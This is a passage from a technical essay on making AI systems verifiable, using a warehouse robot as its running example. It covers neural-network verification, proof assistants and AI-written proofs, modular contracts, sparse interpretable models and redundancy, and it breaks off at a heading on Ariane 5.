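In the first pair, the wider network is 1.83 points more accurate on ordinary pictures, but its certified accuracy is 5.76 points lower. This doesn't show that it is less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many pictures for the wider network as for the standard one. If all the unsettled pictures turned out to be robust, the wider network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%. The wider network is therefore harder to verify, but it may be more robust.

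The unsettled pictures also take a lot of computing time. For the wider network, 1,433 attempts ran for 1,000 seconds each without producing an answer, a total of more than 16 days.

Extra width doesn't always have this effect. In the second pair it made little difference, and on TinyImageNet the wider network did slightly better on both kinds of accuracy, although the verifier timed out more often. An engineer who wants certified accuracy should therefore train several sizes and run the verifier on each.

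### The same function in a harder form

Changing a network's width changes both what it computes and how long it takes to verify, so these comparisons can't separate the two effects. Li and Nguyen separated them in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* using ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing its output for any input.

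In their example, a unit receives a sum z that always lies between 3 and 7. The unit is always on, so a verifier never has to split it. ReluSplitter replaces it with three units:

a = ReLU(z − 4.5)

b = ReLU(4.5 − z)

c = ReLU(a − b + 4.5)

The output c always equals z. If z is 6, then a is 1.5, b is 0 and c is 6. If z is 4, then a is 0, b is 0.5 and c is 4. But a and b are both undecided, because z can be above or below 4.5. They raise the number of undecided units in the small example network from two to four, and the number of possible cases from 4 to 16.

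The rewritten network is also larger, which alone might slow a verifier down. Li and Nguyen therefore made a control version with the same number of added units, none of them undecided. On a set of networks that classify handwritten digits, α,β-CROWN took an average of 7% longer on the control version but 12.6 times as long on the ReluSplitter version. The median increase for the ReluSplitter version was only 10%, so a few problems account for most of the average increase. The slowest took about 150 times as long as before.

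Li and Nguyen also gave two verifiers more time on 55 rewritten image problems that the verifiers had failed to finish. The verifiers had solved the original version of each problem within two minutes, but they solved only seven of the rewritten ones with a limit of 20 minutes.

Verifiers have since improved, and in the 2026 competition α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 problems in the ReluSplitter benchmark. The experiment still shows that verifiability depends on how a network is written as well as on what it does. Floridi's formula for certainty and scope uses only inputs, outputs and errors, so it can't distinguish the two versions, although one may take 150 times as long to verify.

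When a verifier runs out of time on one network, the same behaviour may still be provable on another. Engineers can look for an equivalent network with fewer undecided units, or train a new one in which most units stay on or off throughout the allowed disturbance. An easier version may not exist, and engineers have to check the accuracy of a retrained network again.

### How to judge a claim that a network is "verified"

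Suppose a supplier offers robot B's owner a detector that is "verified robust on 98% of pictures". The owner first needs to know which pictures the supplier left out of the percentage. If the verifier ran out of time on half of the pictures and the supplier counted only the rest, the verifier proved robustness for only 49% of all the pictures. The supplier may also have removed difficult pictures beforehand, or pictures that the detector got wrong even without a disturbance. The useful figure is certified accuracy over a complete set of pictures that the supplier didn't use for training.

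The owner should then compare the disturbance covered by the proof with those listed on the robot's card. Changing each colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 2 levels gives about 10²¹⁴⁷ possible pictures. A proof for this disturbance covers all of them, but they look almost identical to a person, and none shows the same obstacle from a metre to the left or with the lights off.

A proof's usefulness also depends on whether it covers a region that the engineers chose or only the surroundings of individual examples. The ACAS Xu proofs cover every input within certain ranges, including inputs from future flights. A proof about a test picture doesn't extend to the next picture the robot takes. If a detector has a certified accuracy of 66% on 10,000 test pictures, the owner can expect proofs to exist for about 66% of new pictures from the same source, but this is a statistical estimate, like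 any other test result. Checking a particular new picture would require running the verifier on it, and the robot can't wait 1,000 seconds for the result.

Anyone reporting that a network has been verified should name the verifier and state whether its method is sound. Some competition entries use sampling. Ladner and colleagues describe one that reports a property as "proved" merely because a search of many inputs found no violation. If the verifier is sound, agreement with a second verifier written by different people adds confidence in the result, and a proof checked by a separate program adds more. Two verifiers can share a bounding library, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT do, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

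Finally, the proof must be about the network the robot runs. If the supplier retrains the detector, or compresses it to fit a cheaper processor, the old proof no longer applies. The owner should ask for the exact file the supplier verified, the time limit, and the property and disturbance in machine-readable form, then have someone else rerun the verification.

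## Proving the software around the model correct

Robot B could recognise a pane of glass and still hit it if a bug in the program that receives the detector's output stopped the warning from reaching the brakes. Most of an AI system is ordinary software like this program. It consists of explicit instructions, which give it the structure that a trained network lacks, so engineers can often prove that it meets its specification on every input.

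### Model checking

Suppose two robots share a junction that has room for only one. The fleet software keeps a mark that is either "free" or "taken". Before crossing, a robot reads the mark. If it is "free", the robot changes it to "taken" and drives in, then changes it back when it leaves.

A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach. A state records what all the parts are doing at one moment. Here each robot is away, has just read "free", or is inside the junction, and the mark has two values, so there are at most 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states. The checker starts with both robots away and the mark at "free". It lists every state one step can lead to, then every state one step further on, until no new ones appear. It soon finds a collision in which both robots read "free" before either drives in, and then both enter the junction. Testers could run the robots for months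 without seeing this, because robot 2 has to read the mark in the instant before robot 1 changes it. The checker also prints the sequence of steps that led to the collision, which makes the bug easy to fix.

Checking every state is hard because the number of states multiplies with each added component. Ten components with ten states each have 10¹⁰, or ten billion, combinations. A checker that examined a million a second would need just under three hours. With five more components, it would need about 32 years. Engineers call this state explosion and can reduce it in several ways. If the ten components are interchangeable, for example, the checker only needs to know how many are in each state, which leaves 92,378 cases. But engineers often check a simplified model of the software instead, which misses bugs that exist only in the real code.

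### Proof assistants

To repair the junction, the engineers could give it a single token, which a robot must take to enter and return when it leaves. The number of robots inside plus the number of tokens available starts at 0 + 1 = 1. Entering adds a robot and removes a token, leaving does the reverse, and nothing else changes either number. The total is therefore always 1, so two robots can never be inside together.

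An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. This invariant covers a fleet of any size, whereas a model checker that lists the states would have to run again for each number of robots.

A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, is a program that checks such arguments once someone has written them in a formal language. Finding the right invariant can take great ingenuity, but a small program at the core of the assistant can check the finished proof by applying a few fixed rules of logic. Users have to trust this checker, but not whoever wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses for language models because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

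### The price of seL4

The kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the first complete proof of correctness for a general-purpose kernel. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is close to the processor's own instructions. The team wrote an abstract specification of what each operation should do and proved in Isabelle that the C code always follows it. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop.

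The proof is 200,000 lines long, about 23 for every line of C, and took about 20 person-years. About 9 of those went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The remaining 11 are still five times the 2.2 person-years the team spent designing and writing the kernel.

Before the team began to verify the C code in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects. Verification exposed another 144. Most were typing errors or misread specifications, and many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. In one case, the hardware used 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one line of the kernel checked for 0 instead.

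Klein and colleagues also recorded how much work later changes took. Adding an operation that combined several existing ones took a day, and updating the proof took less than a week. Another change introduced single-use permissions to reply to a message. It affected less than 5% of the code, but verifying the kernel again took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort, because the change broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on. Alderson and Doyle's three kinds of complexity include the number of parts and the connections between them, and the connections mattered more here.

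### AI-written proofs

The effort needed to prove software correct fell sharply in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library enormous numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 such tests that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on every input under 64 megabytes, which is more inputs than fuzzing could ever try. Rocq checked the proofs, and the work took a few weeks.

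The proofs are very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a proof of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. It also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. In one of them, certain inputs made libexpat, a library that reads XML files, write past the end of its allocated memory.

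Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean very different things by "formally verified". "Never crashes" is a modest property, since a library that always returned the wrong answer would satisfy it unless the fuzz test checked the answer. The proofs also assume a fixed amount of memory, a program that does one thing at a time, and a RISC-V processor. If the warehouse robots have a different processor, they run a different compiled version, which these proofs don't cover. Anthropic also published specifications that Claude had failed to prove, so 123 is not a success rate.

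Other projects have proved stronger properties. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind verified the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One of the verified properties is forward secrecy, so an attacker who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. A human-guided agent wrote the specifications, and other agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean checked.

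AI can write verification tools as well as proofs, and the tools need checking too. Claude Code wrote Vibecheck, the runner-up in Ladner and colleagues' competition. They recorded no errors by Vibecheck, but the competition's rules can let a false proof stand. Users of Vibecheck therefore have to trust the whole program, whereas users of Claude's Rocq proofs have to trust only Rocq's checker and the specification. Vibecheck's developers could try to prove the program sound, since a verifier is ordinary software.

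### Where verified software still fails

The seL4 proof assumed that the processor, the compiler and the assembly code worked correctly. It also left out the code that starts the machine, so it covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, by the count of Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel.

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and a mistake in the translation can make a program misbehave even if its source code has been proved correct. One remedy is to verify the compiler. The seL4 project's website quotes a study that used about six years of processor time to look for wrong translations by CompCert, a verified C compiler, and found none. The study found wrong translations by every other compiler it tested.

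The other remedy is to prove properties of the compiled program directly, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind did. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports such a proof for an entire Linux program on x86, the processor family in most desktop computers. Such a proof doesn't rely on the compiler being correct, but it applies only to processors that match the written description it uses.

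Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for the bugs that remain after a proof. They spent more than eight months on three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network, and found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashes if a request arrives in two pieces |
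| Verification tools | 3 | After an interruption, the tool can accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing in it stops the system from carrying out a request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

The proofs worked for the parts of the software they covered. The protocols, the rules that keep the computers in agreement, are notoriously hard to get right, and Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs in mature systems that had not been proved correct.

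The failures came from wrong assumptions about what lay outside the proof. One system used an algorithm designed for a reliable network, but sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. In the warehouse, the same mistake could deliver the command "advance 2 metres" twice and send a robot 4 metres forward, even though every line of the verified program worked.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, but a recent case follows the same pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a version of zlib verified in Lean. According to a passage quoted in jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program's own code. The fuzzing did find two bugs outside the scope of the proofs, including a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that supports compiled Lean programs as they run.

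Such bugs are often easy to find once engineers know where to look. The connecting code, tools and specifications in the 2017 study were typically only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these parts alone, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Whether cheaper proofs weaken the trade-off

For software with an exact specification, complexity still makes proofs longer, but length matters much less when a computer both writes and checks them. The comparison with seL4 makes AI look somewhat better than it should, because proving that a library never crashes is easier than proving that a kernel does everything it should. The Signal proofs are a fairer comparison, and they suggest that the fall in price isn't limited to easy properties.

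People still have to decide whether the specification is right. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, three times the length of seL4's C code. Other projects can reuse the processor description, but someone has to review the rest for each new system. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, writing for a company that sells verification, argue that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. Their example is Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who had Claude restate a software toolkit in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the fixes but say that such a run does not show that the code is correct. The proofs apply to the Lean version, and an error in Claude's restatement could hide a bug in the original.

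Anthropic's project also included an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for part of the Python language. OpenNET reports a proof that the interpreter follows a formal definition of Python's behaviour. The proof could not show whether that definition matched Python as people use it. To see whether the interpreter behaved like the standard one, the developers ran both on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were all known edge cases.

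Making software proofs easier to produce helps least with the learned parts. Proving that robot B's controller sends Stop whenever the detector marks a nearby obstacle would remove one cause of collisions, but it would not change the detector's error rate.

Easier verification therefore changes which kind of complexity engineers should prefer. Another thousand lines of planning code may now take little work to verify, while another learned component takes nearly as much as before. Robot B needs a network to find objects in pictures, but not to choose a path, share a junction or decide when to brake. Engineers who use a network for these other jobs give up proofs that they could now obtain. Once they have the proofs, they should shift their testing to where the software meets the network, disk and hardware, by splitting and duplicating messages, filling up the disk, and measuring whether the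 brakes and cameras behave as the specification assumes.

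## Dividing the system into modules

Robot B's software needs a machine-checked proof, its detector needs a verifier's bounds, and its brakes need measurements on the warehouse floor. To combine this evidence into one argument about the whole robot, engineers divide the robot into modules, which are parts that someone can build, check and replace through a defined interface. Dividing a system this way can make an infeasible check easy, but only if the modules are nearly independent, which learned modules often are not.

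### Watchmakers, safes and rooms

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and an unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker puts it down to answer. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch, which takes 111 small assemblies in all. If there is a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a part, Tempus completes an assembly about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) and Hora about nine times in ten (0.99¹⁰).

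Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch, but the exact figure is nearer 2,000. Adding n parts in a row without a call takes (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.01 steps on average, which is 2.3 million for Tempus's watch and 111 × 10.6, or about 1,170, for Hora's. (Simon's shortcut counted the parts that Hora loses to interruptions but not the parts in the assemblies he finishes.)

Checking a system is more like another of Simon's examples, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who can test only complete combinations needs about 50 billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs only about 500. Each click shows that one dial is correct, however the other nine are set. Engineers need a similar way to check each part of a robot independently of the others.

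Most systems are less cleanly separated than the dials. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the links between its parts are weak but not absent. An example is a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Within hours, the cubicles in each room reach the same temperature, almost regardless of the other rooms. The temperature of the whole building evens out over several days, and one thermometer per room is enough to track this. Robot B's detector is like one of these rooms. Its millions of parameters all affect one another, but the planner receives only a short list of obstacles.

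Simon noted that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, although many natural ones are. Engineers therefore can't draw module boundaries anywhere they like. Even weak links between modules matter in the long run. If the detector and the planner write their logs to the same disk, an hour-long test won't reveal that the disk fills up after a month.

### Hiding decisions that may change

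*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) describes a way to choose the boundaries between modules. Its example is a small program that indexes lines of text. The program moves each word of a line to the front in turn and sorts the results, so a reader can find the line "Notes on brakes" under "brakes".

The usual division follows the flowchart, with one module each for input, shifting, sorting and output, and another to run them in order. They share tables in memory, so the programmer of each module has to know how the tables are laid out. Parnas's alternative gives each module a decision to hide. Only the line-storage module contains the details of how the program stores characters, and the other modules call it to get, say, the third character of the second word in line five. Parnas then considered five decisions that somebody might later change:

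| Decision that changes | Modules affected in the flowchart division | Modules affected in Parnas's division |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each word of memory | All | Line storage |
| Indexing the shifted lines instead of storing them | Shifting, sorting, output | Shifting |
| Sorting the whole list in advance | Sorting, output | Sorting |

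Both divisions could produce exactly the same machine code, so the benefit is to the people who have to write, change and understand the program. This benefit comes with a loss of speed, because the modules call one another much more often. Parnas suggested that a tool could merge the modules in the finished program, and compilers now do much of this automatically.

Parnas also found a mistake in his own design. The shifting module guaranteed an order for the shifted lines that no other module needed, which ruled out a version that produced the lines already sorted. A module should therefore guarantee only what other modules need. *On the criteria to be used in decomposing systems into modules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, quotes the paper's concluding advice to start from a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change.

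Robot B's detector, planner and brake controller match the steps of a flowchart, but each can also hide a design decision from the others. If the planner works directly on marked pictures, engineers may have to rewrite it whenever they fit a camera with more pixels. If it works on positions in metres, they can change the camera or add an ultrasonic rangefinder without rewriting the planner.

### Contracts and the 200-millisecond proof

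A contract states what a module guarantees and the assumptions the guarantee depends on. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes the assume-guarantee rule, the simplest way to combine two contracts. If module M₁ has property P whenever condition A is true, and module M₂ makes A true, the two together have P. The hard part is finding a condition A that is strong enough for M₁ to rely on and weak enough for M₂ to guarantee.

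Robot B's modules might have these contracts about timing:

| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | It starts on each picture as soon as the camera takes it | A list of obstacles within 100 milliseconds of the picture |
| Planner | The list contains at most 50 obstacles | A command within 50 milliseconds of the list |
| Brake controller | The command is Stop or Go | A signal to the brakes within 50 milliseconds of the command |

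If all the assumptions are true, the signal reaches the brakes within 100 + 50 + 50 = 200 milliseconds of the picture. Engineers can check this without looking inside any module. The proof still applies if a supplier delivers a detector with ten times as many parameters, as long as it meets the same contract.

The robot's card allows only 100 milliseconds, so the engineers have to speed up the modules or change the card. They must also allow for the camera. At 30 pictures a second, an obstacle can come within 1.5 metres just after one picture and go unrecorded for 33 milliseconds. The full reaction time is therefore up to 233 milliseconds, and the robot needs up to 2 × 0.233 + 1 = 1.47 metres to stop, only 3 centimetres less than the 1.5 metres.

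Suppose a carton bursts and scatters 200 small objects across the aisle. If the planner takes 1 millisecond per obstacle, it needs 200 milliseconds instead of 50. The reaction time rises to 383 milliseconds and the stopping distance to 1.77 metres, so the robot hits an object 1.5 metres away at about 1 metre per second. Every module has met its contract, because the planner's guarantee applied only to lists of up to 50 obstacles. The proof fails because no module guaranteed that the list would be that short. The engineers could repair the proof by having the detector list only the 50 nearest obstacles in the robot's path.

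The timing proof doesn't show that the list is complete. The detector's contract has to guarantee completeness too, and that guarantee remains unproved. But dividing the system confines the doubt to one guarantee of one module, so engineers know what to test hardest.

### Circular assumptions

The timing proof runs in one direction, from the camera to the brakes. Mistakes are easier to make when two modules depend on each other. Suppose two robots exchange maps of the warehouse, and each robot's map is correct if the other's is. Both contracts are true, but both maps could still be wrong, for example by omitting the same glass partition.

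Engineers can avoid this circular reasoning by making the contracts refer to time. Suppose each robot's map is correct after an update if the other's was correct before it, and someone has checked that both maps are correct at the start. Then both are correct after the first update, and so after every later one.

This argument works for properties that must never fail, but not for events that must eventually happen. If two robots meet in a narrow aisle, and each guarantees to move on once the other has backed out, both can satisfy their contracts without ever moving. An engineer should therefore draw an arrow from each assumption to the module that guarantees it. Any loop in the diagram needs either a starting point that someone has checked or, as in the aisle, a rule about who backs out first.

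### Dividing a network or its task for a proof

Verifiers can use the same rule inside a neural network. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong et al., 2025) presents CoVeNN, a method for verifying networks that are too deep for existing verifiers. On a 24-gigabyte graphics card, the existing verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both ran out of memory on one family of image classifiers once the networks had more than nine blocks of layers. CoVeNN cuts a network into consecutive pieces and verifies them one at a time. At each cut, the range guaranteed for each output of one piece becomes the assumption about the matching input of the next. The method handles only networks without loops, so its assumptions are never circular.

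Each range must include every value that can occur at the cut, but be narrow enough to help prove the property. In the paper's example, a quick calculation shows that a value at the cut lies between −5 and 5, which is too wide a range to prove the property. Sampled inputs produce values only between −2 and 2, but other inputs may produce values outside that range. CoVeNN tries a range in between, from −3 to 3. If the verifier can't prove that the value always stays within this range, CoVeNN uses the verifier's calculation to widen it to between −4 and 4, which is still narrow enough to complete the proof.

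Duong and colleagues tested 140 properties of seven networks. α,β-CROWN alone proved 11 and NeuralSAT alone proved 14. CoVeNN, using NeuralSAT on the pieces, proved 95. Without the step that tightens the ranges, CoVeNN proved only 45, so most of the gain came from finding better assumptions. On the deepest network, which had 110 layers, CoVeNN proved 13 of 20 properties, while neither verifier alone could prove any.

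These are large gains, but even the 110-layer network has only 706,000 parameters, and Duong and colleagues didn't tune α,β-CROWN as its own developers would. CoVeNN also can't show that a property is false, so it returns "unknown" when it finds no proof. And the pieces aren't modules in Parnas's sense, since nobody could replace one separately. The conditions at a cut are ranges for many unnamed values, and retraining the network may change all of these ranges.

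Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, also divided the task. They trained and verified a controller that steers a simulated small racing car using lidar, a scanning laser rangefinder. The car safely completes any track made of five kinds of segment in any order. A track of 20 segments can take 5²⁰ forms, or about 95 trillion, but a compositional proof doesn't require checking each one. It is enough to show that the car leaves every kind of segment in a state from which it can safely enter a segment of any kind. Warehouse aisles, corners and junctions might allow a similar division.

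### Why learned parts resist division

A contract protects a module's engineers from changes elsewhere only if the module relies on nothing outside the contract. A programmer can write a planner that uses only the stated meaning of its inputs, but training fits a planner to whatever the inputs happen to contain, including their errors. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) summed up Google's experience of such systems as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", because a trained model mixes its inputs, and a change in one can alter how much weight the model should give to all the others.

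Suppose robot B's old detector reports every distance 20% too short, and engineers train a planner on its reports. The planner learns to brake at a reported 1.2 metres, which is really 1.5, and the robot stops in time. Another team then corrects the detector but leaves the planner unchanged, so the robot now brakes at a true 1.2 metres. It still needs up to 1.47 metres to stop, so the correction causes it to hit the obstacle.

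A contract requiring accurate distances would have exposed the old detector's fault. But a contract can't completely specify a behaviour that has no formula, such as recognising people. Sculley and colleagues point out that engineers turn to machine learning precisely when they can't express the desired behaviour in ordinary program logic.

Their paper reports experience and does not measure how entangled the systems were. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) measured something similar in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. They compared two versions of eight control systems, including a cruise control, a wind turbine and a rocket lander. One version of each had a conventional controller and the other had a controller trained by trial and error. In six of the eight systems, the AI version's design diagram had more blocks and more connections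 between them. They report average increases of 25.7% in the main functional blocks and 20.5% in their connections, but the averages in their table work out at about 21% and 14%.

The differences between systems are much larger than these averages. The diagram for a steam condenser grew from 61 blocks to 215, while the one for a lane-keeping assistant shrank from 604 to 210. A block count also leaves out the parameters inside the network, which are usually the hardest part to verify.

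Yusuf and Gaaloul also ran an automatic search for inputs that would make the controllers break their requirements. On the steam condenser, the search took an average of 0.2 seconds for the conventional version and 73.9 seconds for the AI versions. Across three systems, it found violations of seven out of eight requirements in the conventional versions and five in the AI versions. They conclude that AI makes faults harder to detect, but the AI controllers may have had fewer faults. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because nobody knew how many faults each controller had.

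Engineers can sometimes enforce a contract that they can't prove. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, recommends placing checks between a language model and the tools it controls. To order a part, the warehouse agent must fill in a form with a part number, a quantity and a supplier. An ordinary program then rejects unknown suppliers and quantities above 100, whatever the model's reason for requesting them. Nowaczyk argues that reliability depends chiefly on architecture. That is plausible for such limits, but the program can't check whether the warehouse needed the part. Nowaczyk also warns that when fast and slow layers share control, failures usually come from poor coordination between them.

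### Building structure into a network

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to divide into parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI to continue Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They then searched for circuits, the smallest parts of a network that could still do a given task. On 20 simple tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text equally well.

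One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. The model's attention mechanism uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. When Gao and colleagues froze everything outside such circuits at its average value, the models could still do the tasks, but when they removed only the circuits, performance collapsed.

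Fewer connections to the rest of the network indicate a more separate circuit. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections in total, and the task uses nine of them. A circuit for matching nested brackets is less separate, because its six channels have 283 connections. It detects nesting by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The prediction was correct, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

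This is good evidence that researchers can understand parts of a sparse network well enough to predict failures. But Gao and colleagues tested the circuits on samples of text and didn't prove any contracts. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

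Later papers report more progress in understanding sparse models than in reducing their drawbacks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a July 2026 paper, found that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits the number of neurons active at once rather than the number of weights, and finds that a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity. But *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes weight-sparse models as inefficient on current hardware and difficult to scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, reports that larger sparse models can be both more capable and easier to interpret than smaller ones, although making a model of a given size sparser still reduces its ability.

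Many large language models are already divided into subnetworks, called experts. In these mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each piece of text to only a few of the experts. *RouterInterp* (2026) calls this enforced modularity and suggests that studying it could help researchers find hidden modules in dense networks. The division saves computation, but each expert learns its role during training, so no contract specifies what it must do.

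### Modular and end-to-end driving

Builders of self-driving cars disagree about whether to divide the system into modules. A modular system has separate components that detect other road users, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car. An end-to-end system trains one network to turn sensor readings into a path or into steering and braking commands. Tesla moved its driver-assistance software to an end-to-end network in 2024, while Waymo developed its driverless taxis with separate components for perception and planning.

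Supporters of end-to-end systems argue that every interface discards information. Suppose a detector reports a person only when it is at least 50% sure. If it is 40% sure that a shape at the kerb is a person, the planner receives nothing and the car doesn't slow down, although a 40% chance is an excellent reason to. Designers can add probabilities to the interface, but they have to anticipate each such need. An end-to-end network can learn what matters from the driving, and its training concentrates on errors that make the driving worse. Supporters can also point to Sculley and colleagues' experience, which suggests that the trained modules in a pipeline may be much less separate than they look in its diagram.

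Supporters of modular systems reply that engineers need the interfaces to find and fix faults. After a near miss, engineers can check whether the detector missed the cyclist or the planner failed to use the detector's output. They can then replace the faulty module, test it against its contract and keep calculations such as the 200-millisecond proof. If they retrain an end-to-end network to fix one mistake, its behaviour may change on any input, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

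Crash records can't easily show which kind of system is safer, because competing companies' cars differ in their sensors, maps, training data, roads and human supervision as well as in how their software is divided. A fair trial would change only the architecture, and companies have little reason to run one in public.

Division has a clearer advantage for verification, though mostly on small problems like Ivanov and colleagues' simulated racing car. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied a network that turns camera images into a few quantities for the driving software. They couldn't write down which images a property should cover, so they trained another component to recognise those images from values near the network's output. This makes the proof manageable, but the proof then depends on a second learned component,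 which may be wrong.

A common compromise is to train all the modules together but keep readable outputs between them, such as a list of detected objects. Engineers can still inspect the list, and the network can pass on information that the list leaves out. But the planner may not rely on the list, because joint training can teach it to use unlabelled signals instead. A correct list therefore doesn't guarantee that the planner will choose a sensible path.

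The modular design is the better choice for robot B. The robot's main safety rule depends on distances and times, which are easy to pass through an interface, and some unnecessary stops are acceptable in the warehouse. The argument for end-to-end training is stronger in city traffic, where a driver has to respond to cues that nobody has managed to list.

### Where to put the boundaries

Little information crosses a good boundary between modules, and a program can check the units and limits of whatever does. Engineers should keep a learned component in its own module, rather than spreading learned corrections through the software, so that they can prove the rest of the software correct. They should also record who guarantees each assumption, including any about the building.

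The clearest sign of a bad boundary is that people can't change one module without changing others. Parnas noticed another in the flowchart version of his indexing program, where a programmer had to understand the other modules to understand the output module. Sculley and colleagues list several that are typical of machine learning:

- Modules exchange bare numbers, with nothing to show whether 0.8 is a distance, a probability or a threshold.
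- Teams use a model's output without telling the team that maintains it, so nobody knows what an update will break.
- Engineers correct a model's errors by training a second model on its output, then a third on the second's, until improving any of them makes the whole system worse.

Engineers can test for hidden dependence before they release the robot. In a simulator, they know the true position of every obstacle, so they can replace the detector's list with a perfect one. If robot B then drives worse, its planner has adapted to the detector's mistakes. Before anyone updates the detector, the engineers should retrain the planner on accurate positions with varied errors added.

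## Adding redundancy and checking that failures are independent

Nobody can prove that robot B's detector lists every obstacle, so its engineers might add two more detectors and let the three vote. This is redundancy, the most common way to make a system more robust by making it more complex. Its value depends on how often the detectors miss the same obstacle, and they usually do so far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

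### Two out of three

Suppose each detector misses an obstacle with probability p, and the robot stops if at least two of the three report one. It fails to stop if exactly two detectors miss the obstacle, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do. If the misses are independent, the probability is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.001, this is about three in a million, over 300 times better than a single detector.

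Now suppose that one miss in ten happens because low sun blinds all the cameras at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which redundant parts fail for the same reason. Its probability is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. Each detector's other misses are independent and have a probability of 0.0009, so they add about 3 × 0.0009² = 0.0000024. The total is slightly over one in ten thousand, or 34 times the figure for fully independent misses.

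| Change to the three detectors | Missed obstacles per million |
|---|---|
| None | 102 |
| Halve each detector's independent misses | 101 |
| Add two detectors and require three votes out of five | 100 |
| Halve the common-cause misses | 52 |

Sun shields would therefore help much more than better or additional detectors. Common causes also matter more as the parts improve. At p = 0.001, common causes double the failure rate once they account for about 0.3% of each detector's misses, but at p = 0.0001, 0.03% is enough.

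### Ariane 5

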